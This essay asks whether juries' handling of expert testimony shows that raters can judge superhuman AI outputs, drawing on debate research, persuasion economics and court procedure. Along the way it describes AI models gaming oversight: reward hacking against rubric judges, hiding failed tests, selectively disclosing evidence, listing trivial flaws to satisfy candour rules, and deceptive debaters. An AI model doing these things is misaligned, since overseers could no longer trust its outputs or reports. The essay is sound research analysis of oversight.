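# Where the courtroom analogy fails for rating superhuman AI outputs

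## The argument from juries and the two procedures it compares

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings. The system produces an output, a rater (a person or another model) scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well while the rater can tell good outputs from bad. It gets harder when the system is superhuman at the task, meaning here that the rater could not have produced the output and cannot check it with confidence unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify against their clients' wishes.

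Courts have long faced something similar. Jurors with no medical training listen to a pathologist explain how someone died, perhaps listen to a second pathologist who disagrees, and then decide. Some writers on AI safety take this as a precedent. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Lay jurors reach acceptable verdicts on expert testimony that they could not have produced themselves.
2. Raters of superhuman AI outputs are like jurors in the respects that matter.
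3. So their ratings carry useful information about which outputs are good.

The conclusion allows raters to err often, as long as the outputs they prefer tend to be better than the ones they reject. Perhaps the plainest version of the argument is in *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* by BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI, which points out that jurors are not experts in law or forensics, yet people trust them to decide whether a defendant is guilty. The word "acceptable" in the first premise, the one about courts, obscures the difference between people trusting juries and juries usually being right, which is much harder to establish. If the first premise does hold, the argument depends on the second, so that is the premise to test. Trials and AI ratings differ in many ways, but the analogy is weakened only if they differ in something that makes verdicts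 reliable.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison goes back at least to OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate*, which proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue while a person judges who argued better. Even if both systems understand the subject better than the person does, the person might still be able to tell which had the better argument, much as with "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The post mentions courts only in that parenthetical comparison.

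*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper behind the post, distinguishes three levels of difficulty. At the first, a person can demonstrate the task. At the second, a person cannot perform the task but can judge the result, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. At the third, a person cannot judge even a finished and explained answer, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle to spot. Expert testimony heard on its own is at the third level for most jurors. The hope is that in a debate, an opponent can point out the flaw and so make the problem one that the listener can judge.

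Irving and colleagues, who brought juries into the discussion, call legal argument a useful analogy because experts in court also explain details to people with no knowledge of the field. They want to learn when such arguments lead to the truth and when they fail, so that they can design better debates, and they do not offer juries as proof that debate works. They also note that a lawyer must argue for the client whatever the facts, while a debating AI chooses its own answer. Both AIs may choose the same one, so neither is assigned to defend a falsehood.

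*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) is more critical of litigation. In its experiments, people debated questions about stories that the rater had not read. The paper compares this method with the adversarial system of common-law countries, which is meant to bring out the best evidence by giving each side a zealous advocate. It also lists legal scholars' complaints about that system: verdicts can depend on the advocates' skill, American prosecutors have more money and forensic help than defendants do, lawyers surprise each other with evidence they have held back, and trials cost so much that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead.

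They point out that some of these problems need not carry over to AI. A developer can put the same model on both sides, which removes the gap in skill, and long arguments between machines are cheap to run. The usual legal alternative is an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. This option isn't available for AI, because the magistrate would have to be a system already trained to seek the truth, and anyone who knew how to train one would not need the adversarial set-up. Others have searched the law of evidence for rules that AI debaters could follow. That law keeps some relevant material from jurors for fear that they will misjudge it.

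*Writeup*, a progress report on debate research, contains a version of the argument. If people without expertise can reliably get human experts to give helpful answers, developers can use similar mechanisms to train AI on tasks that no human can evaluate directly. If they cannot, training AI on open-ended tasks will probably be difficult too. On this reasoning, even a poor record in the courts would be useful evidence, because it would warn of that difficulty.

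*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws a legal analogy that has little to do with juries. It compares the AI model to a judge, who interprets rules and past cases and applies them to new cases. That comparison concerns how a powerful decision-maker should interpret its instructions. It leaves open whether a listener can assess a speaker who knows more, and the jury argument depends on the answer.

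### Debate is not ordinary rating

Nearly everyone who invokes the jury does so to support debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a rater. In ordinary rating, the rater scores one model's output without hearing from an opponent. BlueDot uses the jury to explain why debate might succeed where rating single responses fails. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make a similar argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Once AI matches or exceeds human ability across many tasks, people may struggle to judge its actions efficiently, and one proposed remedy is a second superhuman system that points out flaws in the first one's outputs. Anyone who cites the jury to defend ordinary ratings is therefore borrowing a comparison made for debate, which was proposed because of doubts that ordinary ratings would suffice.

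Experimenters call the case without an opponent consultancy. A single expert, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to convince the rater. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on human ratings. It is a worst case because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer exactly half the time, whereas a model trained by RLHF may be right more often and nobody has told it to deceive.

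*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a series of procedures in which a language model acts as judge and scores the answers of a stronger model. In the simplest, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. In the next, the model that gave the answer also argues for it. In the debate procedure, a second model, the critic, assesses the answer of the first, the proposer, and may agree or disagree. A jury trial resembles this debate, but a good deal of training is closer to the simplest procedure.

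In RLHF, raters often pick the better of two outputs, but this only superficially resembles a contest between two parties. Both outputs usually come from the same model, neither contains a reply to the other, and the same model learns from the result whichever one wins. The rater is in roughly the same position as a juror who reads two drafts of the prosecution's closing speech.

### How a jury trial works

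American jury trials usually follow this pattern, though details vary between jurisdictions. The two parties are a prosecutor and a defendant in a criminal case, or a plaintiff and a defendant in a civil one. The trial begins with jury selection, during which the lawyers may challenge a candidate for cause, such as evident bias, or peremptorily, which means without giving a reason.

*Fundamentals of a Jury Trial*, a guide from the Tehama County court in California, sets out the order of a criminal trial. The prosecutor outlines the case in an opening statement, and the defence may give its own then or later. The prosecutor calls witnesses, whom the defence may cross-examine. The defence may then call its own witnesses, whom the prosecutor may cross-examine. The prosecutor may respond with rebuttal evidence before both sides give closing arguments.

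Most of the evidence is sworn testimony. As South Carolina Courts explain to jurors, the lawyer who called a witness asks questions first, in direct examination, and the other side's lawyer may then cross-examine. Jurors can also take exhibits, such as documents, photographs and X-rays, into the jury room. Expert witnesses are questioned in the same way. Usually one party has chosen and paid the expert, and the other party's lawyer has prepared to attack the testimony, often with advice from a rival expert. Jurors therefore usually hear an expert's claim along with whatever a motivated opponent could find wrong with it.

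The burden of proof determines which side loses if the jurors remain unconvinced. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that cannot make up its mind about the experts should not convict. The side with the burden also opens and ends the closing arguments, according to *Trial Process*, from the Geauga County Courts in Ohio.

Before the jurors withdraw, the court judge instructs them on the law and on the issues they must decide. According to a Lumen Learning course text on business law, each lawyer drafts instructions that would help their client, while the court judge often uses standard wording that appeal courts have accepted before. Standard wording is safer because appeal courts have overturned many verdicts over a wrong instruction.

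The jurors then elect a foreperson, discuss the evidence in private and return a verdict. The case may continue after that, and the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* goes on to cover post-verdict motions, judgment, sentencing and appeals. An appeal court mostly reviews whether the trial followed the law and does not normally reweigh the testimony. The verdict binds the parties, but the experts who testified are largely unaffected by it and may appear in another case the next month.

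### How a training cycle works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score as its reward. Training then adjusts the model to score higher.

1. The training software draws a prompt from a large stock, say a user's question about chest pain.
2. The model writes one or more outputs in response.
3. A rater, or a model standing in for one, scores the outputs.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
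5. The cycle starts again with new prompts and the slightly altered model.

The versions differ mainly at the third step. In RLHF, people compare or score a sample of outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would have given. The reward model then does most of the scoring because having people do it would cost too much. Irving and colleagues proposed doing the same for debate, since there might never be enough human time to judge every debate. So a human rater in RLHF often resembles a juror whose past verdicts are used to predict many more. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the judgments instead of people.

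AI judges commonly work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the arithmetic. For every criterion the AI judge answers yes or no, and the output's score is:

score = (total weight of the criteria the output meets) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

A rubric can give negative weights to things an output should not do. Imagine a rubric for the chest-pain question that awards 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 4 for recommending a drug without a warning. An output that does only the first two scores 8/8, or 1. An output that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends a drug without a warning scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Plesner and colleagues then compared each score with those of the other outputs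 for the same prompt, so an output gained from being better than the others, whatever its absolute score.

The procedure is fast. One of the AI judges, a mid-sized open model called Gemma 4 26B, took about half a second to grade each output on a single high-end chip, or about 14 hours of chip time for 96,000 outputs.

Some tasks need no rater. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, software can check the output against the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of anyone's opinion. Developers call this a verifiable reward. On other tasks, the score's accuracy depends on the rater, and some rater errors do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false positive, where the rater accepts a wrong output as right, teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the opposite error only withholds a reward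 from a good answer. Criminal courts also treat their two kinds of error unequally, through the burden of proof. A rubric score has no such default for doubtful cases. The AI judge has to answer yes or no to each criterion, and a doubtful yes counts as much as a certain one.

### Who does the rating in 2026

How people and models share the work depends on the task. Verifiable rewards cover much of mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, researchers increasingly use AI judges with rubrics. Plesner and colleagues trained models this way on medical, legal and financial questions, and Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did so for creative writing and health advice in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They explain that the method is appealing because nothing exists to check a story against and human annotation is expensive. They also warn that AI judges with fixed rubrics are imprecise, and that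 a model in training can learn to exploit the judges' errors instead of doing the task better (reward hacking).

Models can even write the criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes systems in which one component proposes a rubric for each task and an AI judge applies it. The paper also criticizes AI judges for often evaluating a response just by reading it. A juror who did that would decide the case from one side's written brief, without seeing any exhibits.

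People still do some of this work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the company engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Human experts also help to write rubrics and select training data. People often check the results at the end, too. Motwani and colleagues had human raters compare their trained model's creative writing with the original model's, and the raters preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time.

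It isn't clear that people are better raters than AI models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The most common answer of three people was correct on 62.5% of items, against 65.3% for an AI model. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that models found hard, so these percentages are weak evidence about ratings in general, but they do make it difficult to assume that a human rater is safer than a model.

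The jury argument concerns a rater weaker than the system it rates, and not all of this evidence fits that description. Plesner and colleagues found that cheap AI judges often trained models nearly as well as the best judge they tried, but their judges were at least as large as the models being trained, and mostly larger. Their setup is closer to a teacher marking homework, an analogy they use themselves, than to a juror listening to a pathologist. Elasky and colleagues paired each AI judge with a stronger model, so their study is closer to the case in dispute.

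### Four questions to put to any difference

A list of differences between trials and ratings could go on forever, and most entries would prove nothing. Four questions sort them.

1. Does the court's reliability depend on the feature?
2. Does AI rating lack it?
3. Could developers supply it?
4. Which way does the difference point: does it make the precedent more reassuring for AI rating, or less?

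If the answer to the first question is no, the difference doesn't matter to the argument. If the court does depend on the feature and ratings lack it, the answer to the third question determines how serious the problem is. For instance, developers can add a missing opponent with extra resources, and the second premise might then hold for the improved procedure but fail for the ordinary one. The fourth question is needed because not every departure from the courtroom is a defect. In court, a brilliant advocate may face a poor one, and a developer can avoid that mismatch by putting the same model on both sides of a debate.

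One difference that should fail the test is that jurors sit in a room together. According to *Steps in a Jury Trial*, from the 19th Circuit Court in Illinois, jurors withdraw to a private room and may talk to nobody outside it except the court judge, and only if they have questions. AI raters don't meet this way. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people answered one item at a time on an online platform, and software counted their votes. Developers could easily supply a substitute for the room by putting several raters on a video call or letting several AI judges exchange messages. But the court's reliability does not seem to depend on the room. If twelve jurors deliberated by video, equally cut off from outside influence and with the same exhibits, there is no obvious reason to expect worse verdicts.

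The jury room does offer two things that might matter, though. Jurors exchange reasons there, so one can catch what another missed, and people who want to pressure them can't reach them. Neither requires a physical room, and each needs to be tested separately against the four questions.

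## One persuader and no opponent

Persuasion is one-sided when a listener hears about a question only from someone who gains if the listener agrees. This happens when a prosecutor is alone with a court judge, or when the output of a model trained on approval goes straight to a rater. Consultancy reproduces this situation in the laboratory.

Suppose a pathologist wants to testify that a bruise proves the victim was struck. An opposing lawyer can supply missing evidence, such as a laboratory report the pathologist left out. The lawyer can also rebut the false claim by showing that such bruises often come from falls. A pathologist who expects all this may decide not to make the claim. This deterrence is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the transcript, but jurors may benefit a lot from it even if they never see an expert discredited in cross-examination.

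If a persuader never lies, an opponent has no false claims to rebut or deter. The opponent can then help only with missing evidence, and a lone persuader can do a lot with that.

### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The court judge wants the correct verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert. The law then requires him to report the full result.

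If he doesn't investigate at all, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than 50%. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with something in between, an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. One can picture a forensic test that never misses a culprit but often implicates other people too. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

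| | Test incriminates | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 people the test incriminates, 30 are guilty. An incriminating result therefore makes guilt exactly 50% likely, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

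It may seem that a rational judge should see through this and refuse to go along. But there is nothing to see through. The incriminating result really does raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, and by her own standard she would be wrong to ignore it. The laws of probability require only that her beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

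Within that limit, the prosecutor can distribute her beliefs across cases however he likes. He makes her just confident enough to convict in as many cases as he can. This leaves 40 cases in which she becomes certain of innocence, but he loses nothing there, because she would have acquitted those people anyway.

The prosecutor's reports, though truthful, do not make the judge more accurate. She correctly acquits 40 defendants and correctly convicts 30, so she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. The reports only replace 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

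A stricter judge limits the damage. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the prosecutor can add innocent people only until the guilty make up a share *t* of those convicted. As long as *t* is above 30%, this gives:

share of defendants convicted = 0.3 ÷ *t*

With *t* at 50%, the share convicted is 60%, as before. With *t* at 90%, it falls to about 33%, and only about 3 of the 33 people convicted are innocent. So a demanding burden of proof protects defendants even from a cleverly one-sided investigation, though the prosecutor keeps some advantage. Robertson extended the example to judges who dread convicting the innocent, and found that the prosecutor benefits even when that dread is extreme, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it.

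Ratings often have a low standard of proof. When a rater compares two outputs, the one that looks better wins, even by a narrow margin. A rubric's yes-or-no criteria don't specify a burden of proof either.

The persuader's advantage also depends on the yes-or-no form of the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains nothing by shaping the evidence if its payoff rises in straight proportion to the listener's belief. A rater could score each output with the probability that it is correct, and training could use that score as the reward. If the rater's probabilities are sound, whatever the persuader gains on some outputs by arranging the evidence, it loses on others. Developers could adopt this scoring without adding an opponent, but it would only help if the rater knew how much each piece of evidence was worth.

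### Which assumptions fit a trained model

The example assumes what economists call commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the investigation's result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for prosecutors by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who fails to disclose important evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. No such duty automatically binds a model. It could run five tests on its own code, see one fail and report only the four that passed.

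In another respect, a model is more committed than any prosecutor. Its parameters stay fixed between rounds of training, and they determine what it shows the rater, given what it has worked out. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a school that fixes in advance how much its grades will reveal by adopting a coarse grading policy. But employers can read the school's policy, and the judge in the courtroom example also knows that the test implicates three in seven innocent people and allows for it. A rater who reads a confident paragraph from a model has no comparable figure, unless the developer has measured how often such paragraphs are wrong on questions with known answers.

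Commitment favours the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would let him gain more than he does in their model, so 60% is the highest conviction rate he can achieve. But that limit holds only for a listener who draws exactly the right conclusions from what she hears. A judge who mistook the sloppy test for a perfect one would convict everyone it implicated, so the prosecutor could order a test that implicates all 100 defendants.

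The judge also knows what the prosecutor wants. Raters know something similar about a model trained on approval, but this helps them less, because doing the task well is often the best way to win approval, and raters can't tell which outputs are exceptions. General suspicion doesn't help much either. If a rater marks every output down by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, so the model learns the same thing from a comparison.

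Finally, the prosecutor knows how likely the judge thinks guilt is before the case begins. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and gives him only the court's record, a conviction rate of 40%. If the judge convicts at 50%, the guilt rate could be as low as 20%, if every conviction was borderline and everyone acquitted was certainly innocent, or almost as high as 70%, if everyone convicted was certainly guilty and every acquittal was borderline. The paper works out which investigations serve such a prosecutor best. A model that learns from ratings also starts with data about approval and no theory of the rater, but it gets more data with every round of training.

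### When a sceptical listener needs no opponent

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) reached a more encouraging result in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and found that competition may be unnecessary. A single interested party can be enough if the listener understands the game, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the party wants.

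An engineer has run ten tests on a bridge and wants a client to buy it. The engineer can show or withhold each result but can't forge one, and the client knows there were ten tests. If the engineer shows seven passes and withholds the other three results, the client assumes the bridge failed those three tests. An engineer with eight passes therefore has a reason to show all eight, one with nine has a reason to show all nine, and so on. The engineer gains nothing by withholding results, and the client learns all ten without hearing from a rival engineer.

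This is consistent with the prosecutor example, because the client's scepticism draws out only what the engineer knows, while the prosecutor benefits from what he has arranged not to know. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version in which he may conceal results, as long as the judge can verify whatever he does say and knows which investigation he chose. Her scepticism forces him to disclose every result, and she convicts 60 people in 100, as before. Scepticism can draw out evidence that someone is withholding, but it can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran, which an opponent could have ordered.

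The bridge argument works only if the client can check what the engineer says and knows what the engineer could have said. Raters of superhuman outputs can do some of this checking, such as running a program or looking up a citation. But the outputs in dispute are the ones a rater can't check with confidence unaided, and the model can claim success on those without penalty.

Knowing what is missing is probably harder. A rater who reads a contract several thousand pages long doesn't know which clause should have come with a warning. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic model of selective disclosure, uses the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may earn more from one of the options. The doctor doesn't have to lie, because the patient can't hold an omission against the doctor if she doesn't know there was anything to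 mention.

Rubrics fix some of this, because they let an AI judge mark an omission as a failure, just as the client does with the missing tests. But a rubric can only list what its author knows about. If a model knows of a risk that the author has never heard of, it loses no points for leaving that risk out.

Many people are too trusting even when the information is simple. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender could show a receiver some private information or withhold it. Senders withheld the information when it was unfavourable, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they did, at least without repeated feedback. Senders were right on average about how receivers would react, and how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected.

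Milgrom and Roberts also warn that adding a competitor isn't generally enough to fix the problem when the listener is naive or poorly informed. Competition can make up for the listener's ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, so what each party stands to gain matters a great deal.

### People who know that they have heard one side

Perhaps raters could simply allow for the missing side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University six short legal cases, two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. Some students read a neutral summary alone or with one side's arguments. Others, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted. Every student then estimated how many of 20 such jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they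 were 90% sure contained the true number. (The researchers used "plaintiff" to include the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases.)

The task was about as easy as one-sided judgment can get. The researchers repeatedly told the readers who saw only one side that the jurors had seen more. The arguments added no facts to the summary, and anyone could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

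Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments estimated 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's estimated 9.5, and those who read both sides estimated 11.3. One-sided readers were also more confident, giving ranges that averaged 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for readers of both sides. But they were no more accurate. Students who read only the plaintiff's side missed the actual vote share by an average of 22 percentage points, while those who read only the defendant's side and those who read both missed by 18.

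A gap of 2.8 votes out of 20 is modest, but it grew when the arguments were more vivid. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver speeches of nearly four minutes, styled as closing arguments. The gap between those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer and those who saw only the defendant's rose to almost 5 votes. In the written cases, the bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and much smaller when one side was clearly right.

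These experiments compare students with other students. The correct answer was the decision of jurors who had both sides' arguments, and a just court may have decided differently. So the experiments are good evidence that hearing one side shifts people's judgment even when they know they are hearing only one side, but they are no evidence that hearing both sides leads people to the truth.

The researchers also found a simple remedy. Before a group of 149 Stanford students made their estimates, the researchers asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students rated the absent side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the bias came more from not thinking about that side than from a low opinion of it. A developer could add such a question to any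 rating form or AI judge's instructions. It would probably work less well for superhuman outputs, however, because the students could imagine the arguments they were missing. A rater who could imagine the best objection to a superhuman output would already have done most of the work of checking it.

### Hearings where only one side appears

Courts sometimes decide after hearing only one side, in what lawyers call an *ex parte* hearing. When police ask a judge for a warrant to search a house, the occupant isn't there to object, because a warning would give them time to hide evidence. A US grand jury decides whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to bring charges, and it normally hears no defence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests for secret surveillance and searches, usually hears only from the government. These hearings are much closer to ordinary AI rating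 than a jury trial is, because in each one a decision-maker with limited time assesses a case prepared by one interested party, and nobody has the job of challenging it.

Applicants to the surveillance court nearly always succeed. In 2024 the court received 352 applications and denied none in full, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. It granted 267 orders as proposed, modified 72 (including three of a special type outside the total of 352) and denied 15 in part. The court was a little tougher in 2025, when it granted 157 of 257 proposed applications, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, according to a U.S. Department of Justice report.

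The best evidence on ordinary search warrants comes from *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), which UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) describes as the largest quantitative analysis of warrants so far. In the study, judges eventually approved 98% of the warrants, and over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and in one case out of ten the judge opened, read and approved the warrant within a minute.

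One innocent explanation for high approval rates is that police and prosecutors know roughly what a court will accept, so they don't bring weak cases. The surveillance court's procedure makes this especially likely, because the government can submit a draft and learn the court's view before filing a final version. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a draft as a denial if the government drops it after hearing that the court would refuse. But if the court's questions lead the government to add facts and the court then approves the application, it can appear in the statistics as an ordinary grant. The court also changed or cut back 97 of the 257 proposals (38%) in 2025, which suggests that it doesn't approve them automatically.

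A high approval rate could mean that the applications were good or that the court was undemanding. The reading times are more informative. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies. Approval rates for AI outputs are ambiguous in the same way. If raters approve 98% of a model's outputs, the model may be very good, or it may have learned what they let through.

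### The duty to disclose bad facts

Lawyers' professional rules treat the absence of an opponent as a defect to correct. Normally, advocates don't have to present facts that hurt their own clients. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* applied this principle when it concluded that a lawyer did not have to give an administrative law judge a doctor's letter that would hurt the client's case.

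In an *ex parte* hearing, the duty is reversed. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which many states have adopted, requires the lawyer to disclose every material fact they know that the court needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse" (as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch). *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, part of a legal treatise, explains that the court must still try to reach a just result and consider the absent party's position, but it gets its facts only from the lawyer who appears. The North Carolina opinion quotes the scholar Wolfram, who wrote that disclosure "is required to correct the deficiencies of the adversary system".

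When an advocate has no opponent, the legal profession changes what the advocate has to do. It doesn't assume that a careful judge, even with years of training in weighing evidence, can reliably make up for the missing opponent. Some one-sided hearings lack this safeguard. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court declined to require federal prosecutors to show grand juries evidence in the suspect's favour. But an indictment only leads to a trial, where the defence can present its case.

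The duty of candour replaces only part of what an opponent does. It brings out only missing evidence that the lawyer already knows about, so a lawyer who avoided asking an awkward question has nothing to disclose. Nobody rebuts a mistaken claim, and deterrence depends on the fear of professional punishment if the truth emerges later. When an application to the surveillance court raises a novel or significant question of law, the court must appoint an outside adviser, known as an *amicus curiae*, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate. The court and its court of review made seven such appointments in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

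Developers could impose something like the duty of candour on a model by instructing it to list the weaknesses of its own output and rewarding it for listing real ones. This duty would be hard to enforce. A lawyer who hides a bad fact risks their career if it comes out, but a rater who can't find the flaws in an output also can't tell whether the model has listed them all. The model could learn to list small flaws that raters forgive.

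### Two outputs are not two sides

Raters often see two outputs side by side, and someone might argue that this already gives each output an opponent. The comparison does supply a little of the missing evidence. If one answer about a medicine mentions a dangerous interaction and the other doesn't, the rater learns of the risk and can mark down the answer that omitted it.

How often this happens depends on how often the model makes the mistake. Suppose one model produces both outputs independently, as is usual, and makes a particular mistake in one output out of ten. Nine in ten of the faulty outputs will then be paired with one that lacks the mistake, and the contrast may alert the rater. If the model makes the mistake in nine outputs out of ten, only one in ten of the faulty outputs will be paired this way. Comparison is therefore much less likely to expose consistent mistakes, where a rater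 most needs help, than occasional ones. Even when the outputs differ, the rater still has to work out which is right.

Comparing two outputs doesn't provide the other benefits of an opponent, because neither output replies to the other. Without rebuttal, there is little to deter a false claim, and a bold one may well win the comparison. Taking the outputs from different models makes shared mistakes less likely, but there is still no cross-examination. To get that, a developer has to show one model the other's answer and reward it for finding errors.

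## Two advocates before a judge who knows less than either

An opponent helps a listener less when the opponent is badly prepared or knows no more than the listener does. Debate is meant for training AI systems, but a second advocate might also help a rater judge a single output, even if no model is trained on the verdict. This more modest claim is easier to test, and researchers have done so repeatedly.

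### Unequal lawyers

The argument from juries tends to assume that the two sides at a trial are evenly matched. Frankel and Findley, two of the legal critics Michael and colleagues cite, complained of unequal skill and resources, and Findley added that the prosecution has better access to the crime scene. A third critic, Frank, argued in 1949 that the way lawyers handle witnesses can distort the facts themselves. If he was right, jurors can't assume two distorted accounts will cancel out.

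How often the lawyer changes the outcome is hard to measure because lawyers and clients usually choose each other, so a lawyer may have a good record only from taking easy cases. Philadelphia inadvertently avoided this problem in 1993, when its public defenders began to take every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer, while judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) uses this rule to compare outcomes in cases from 1994 to 2005. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

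A defendant's place in the queue decided which kind of lawyer they got, so the two groups should have contained about the same share of guilty people. For every 100 murder convictions with appointed lawyers, the same defendants would have received about 81 with public defenders. In the other 19 cases, one kind of lawyer led to the right result and the other to the wrong one, but the study can't show which. Public defenders may have kept innocent people out of prison, or they may have helped murderers avoid a murder conviction. Both groups received about the same number of guilty findings across all charges, so courts probably convicted some of the 19 of a lesser crime instead.

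The difference may have had little to do with eloquence. The public defenders worked in pairs, brought in investigators and social workers when they needed them, and had some money of their own for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer had to ask a court judge for that money. If the judge refuses to pay for a defense pathologist, the jurors hear only the prosecution's pathologist, which leaves them with one persuader on what may be the most important question. The figures cover whole cases, so some of the difference may also have arisen before any jury sat.

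Courts therefore seem to depend on a balance they often lack. This casts doubt on the first premise of the jury argument, that jurors reach acceptable verdicts on expert testimony. It also means AI developers could improve on the courts here.

### Two copies of one model

The simplest improvement is to have a model argue against a copy of itself, because the two sides are then more evenly matched than any two lawyers are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

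The copies may still be unevenly matched, because one has to defend a false answer and its training may have made it bad at that. Carro and colleagues told each debater to stick to a consistent line of argument because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and differ only in wording. If the debater defending the false answer is bad at deception, debate will look more reliable in tests than it would be with a model that had learned to deceive. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, add that some positions may be easier for models to argue for, whether or not those positions are true.

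Copies also share blind spots because they learned from the same data. Two pathologists may have trained at different hospitals and read different studies, so one may know what the other has missed. If a model's training data left it believing that a certain drug is safe to take with grapefruit juice, the proposer will recommend the drug and the critic won't object. The rater may take their agreement as confirmation, even though the second copy adds little independent evidence. A developer could reduce this risk by using two different models, but it is hard to find two that have independent knowledge and argue equally well.

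### An early benchmark with human debaters

Michael and colleagues used human debaters in a 2023 experiment because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and raters. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the rater saw only a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct.

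Each debater defended one answer in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could be quoted from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. After each round the rater gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. In consultancy, the lone expert had twice the space.

Raters chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that even a perfect rater would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Consultants were dishonest in about half the sessions and deceived the rater in 40% of those, so raters must have been right almost 90% of the time when the consultant was honest. Having an opponent therefore helped mainly by making it harder for a dishonest advocate to deceive the rater.

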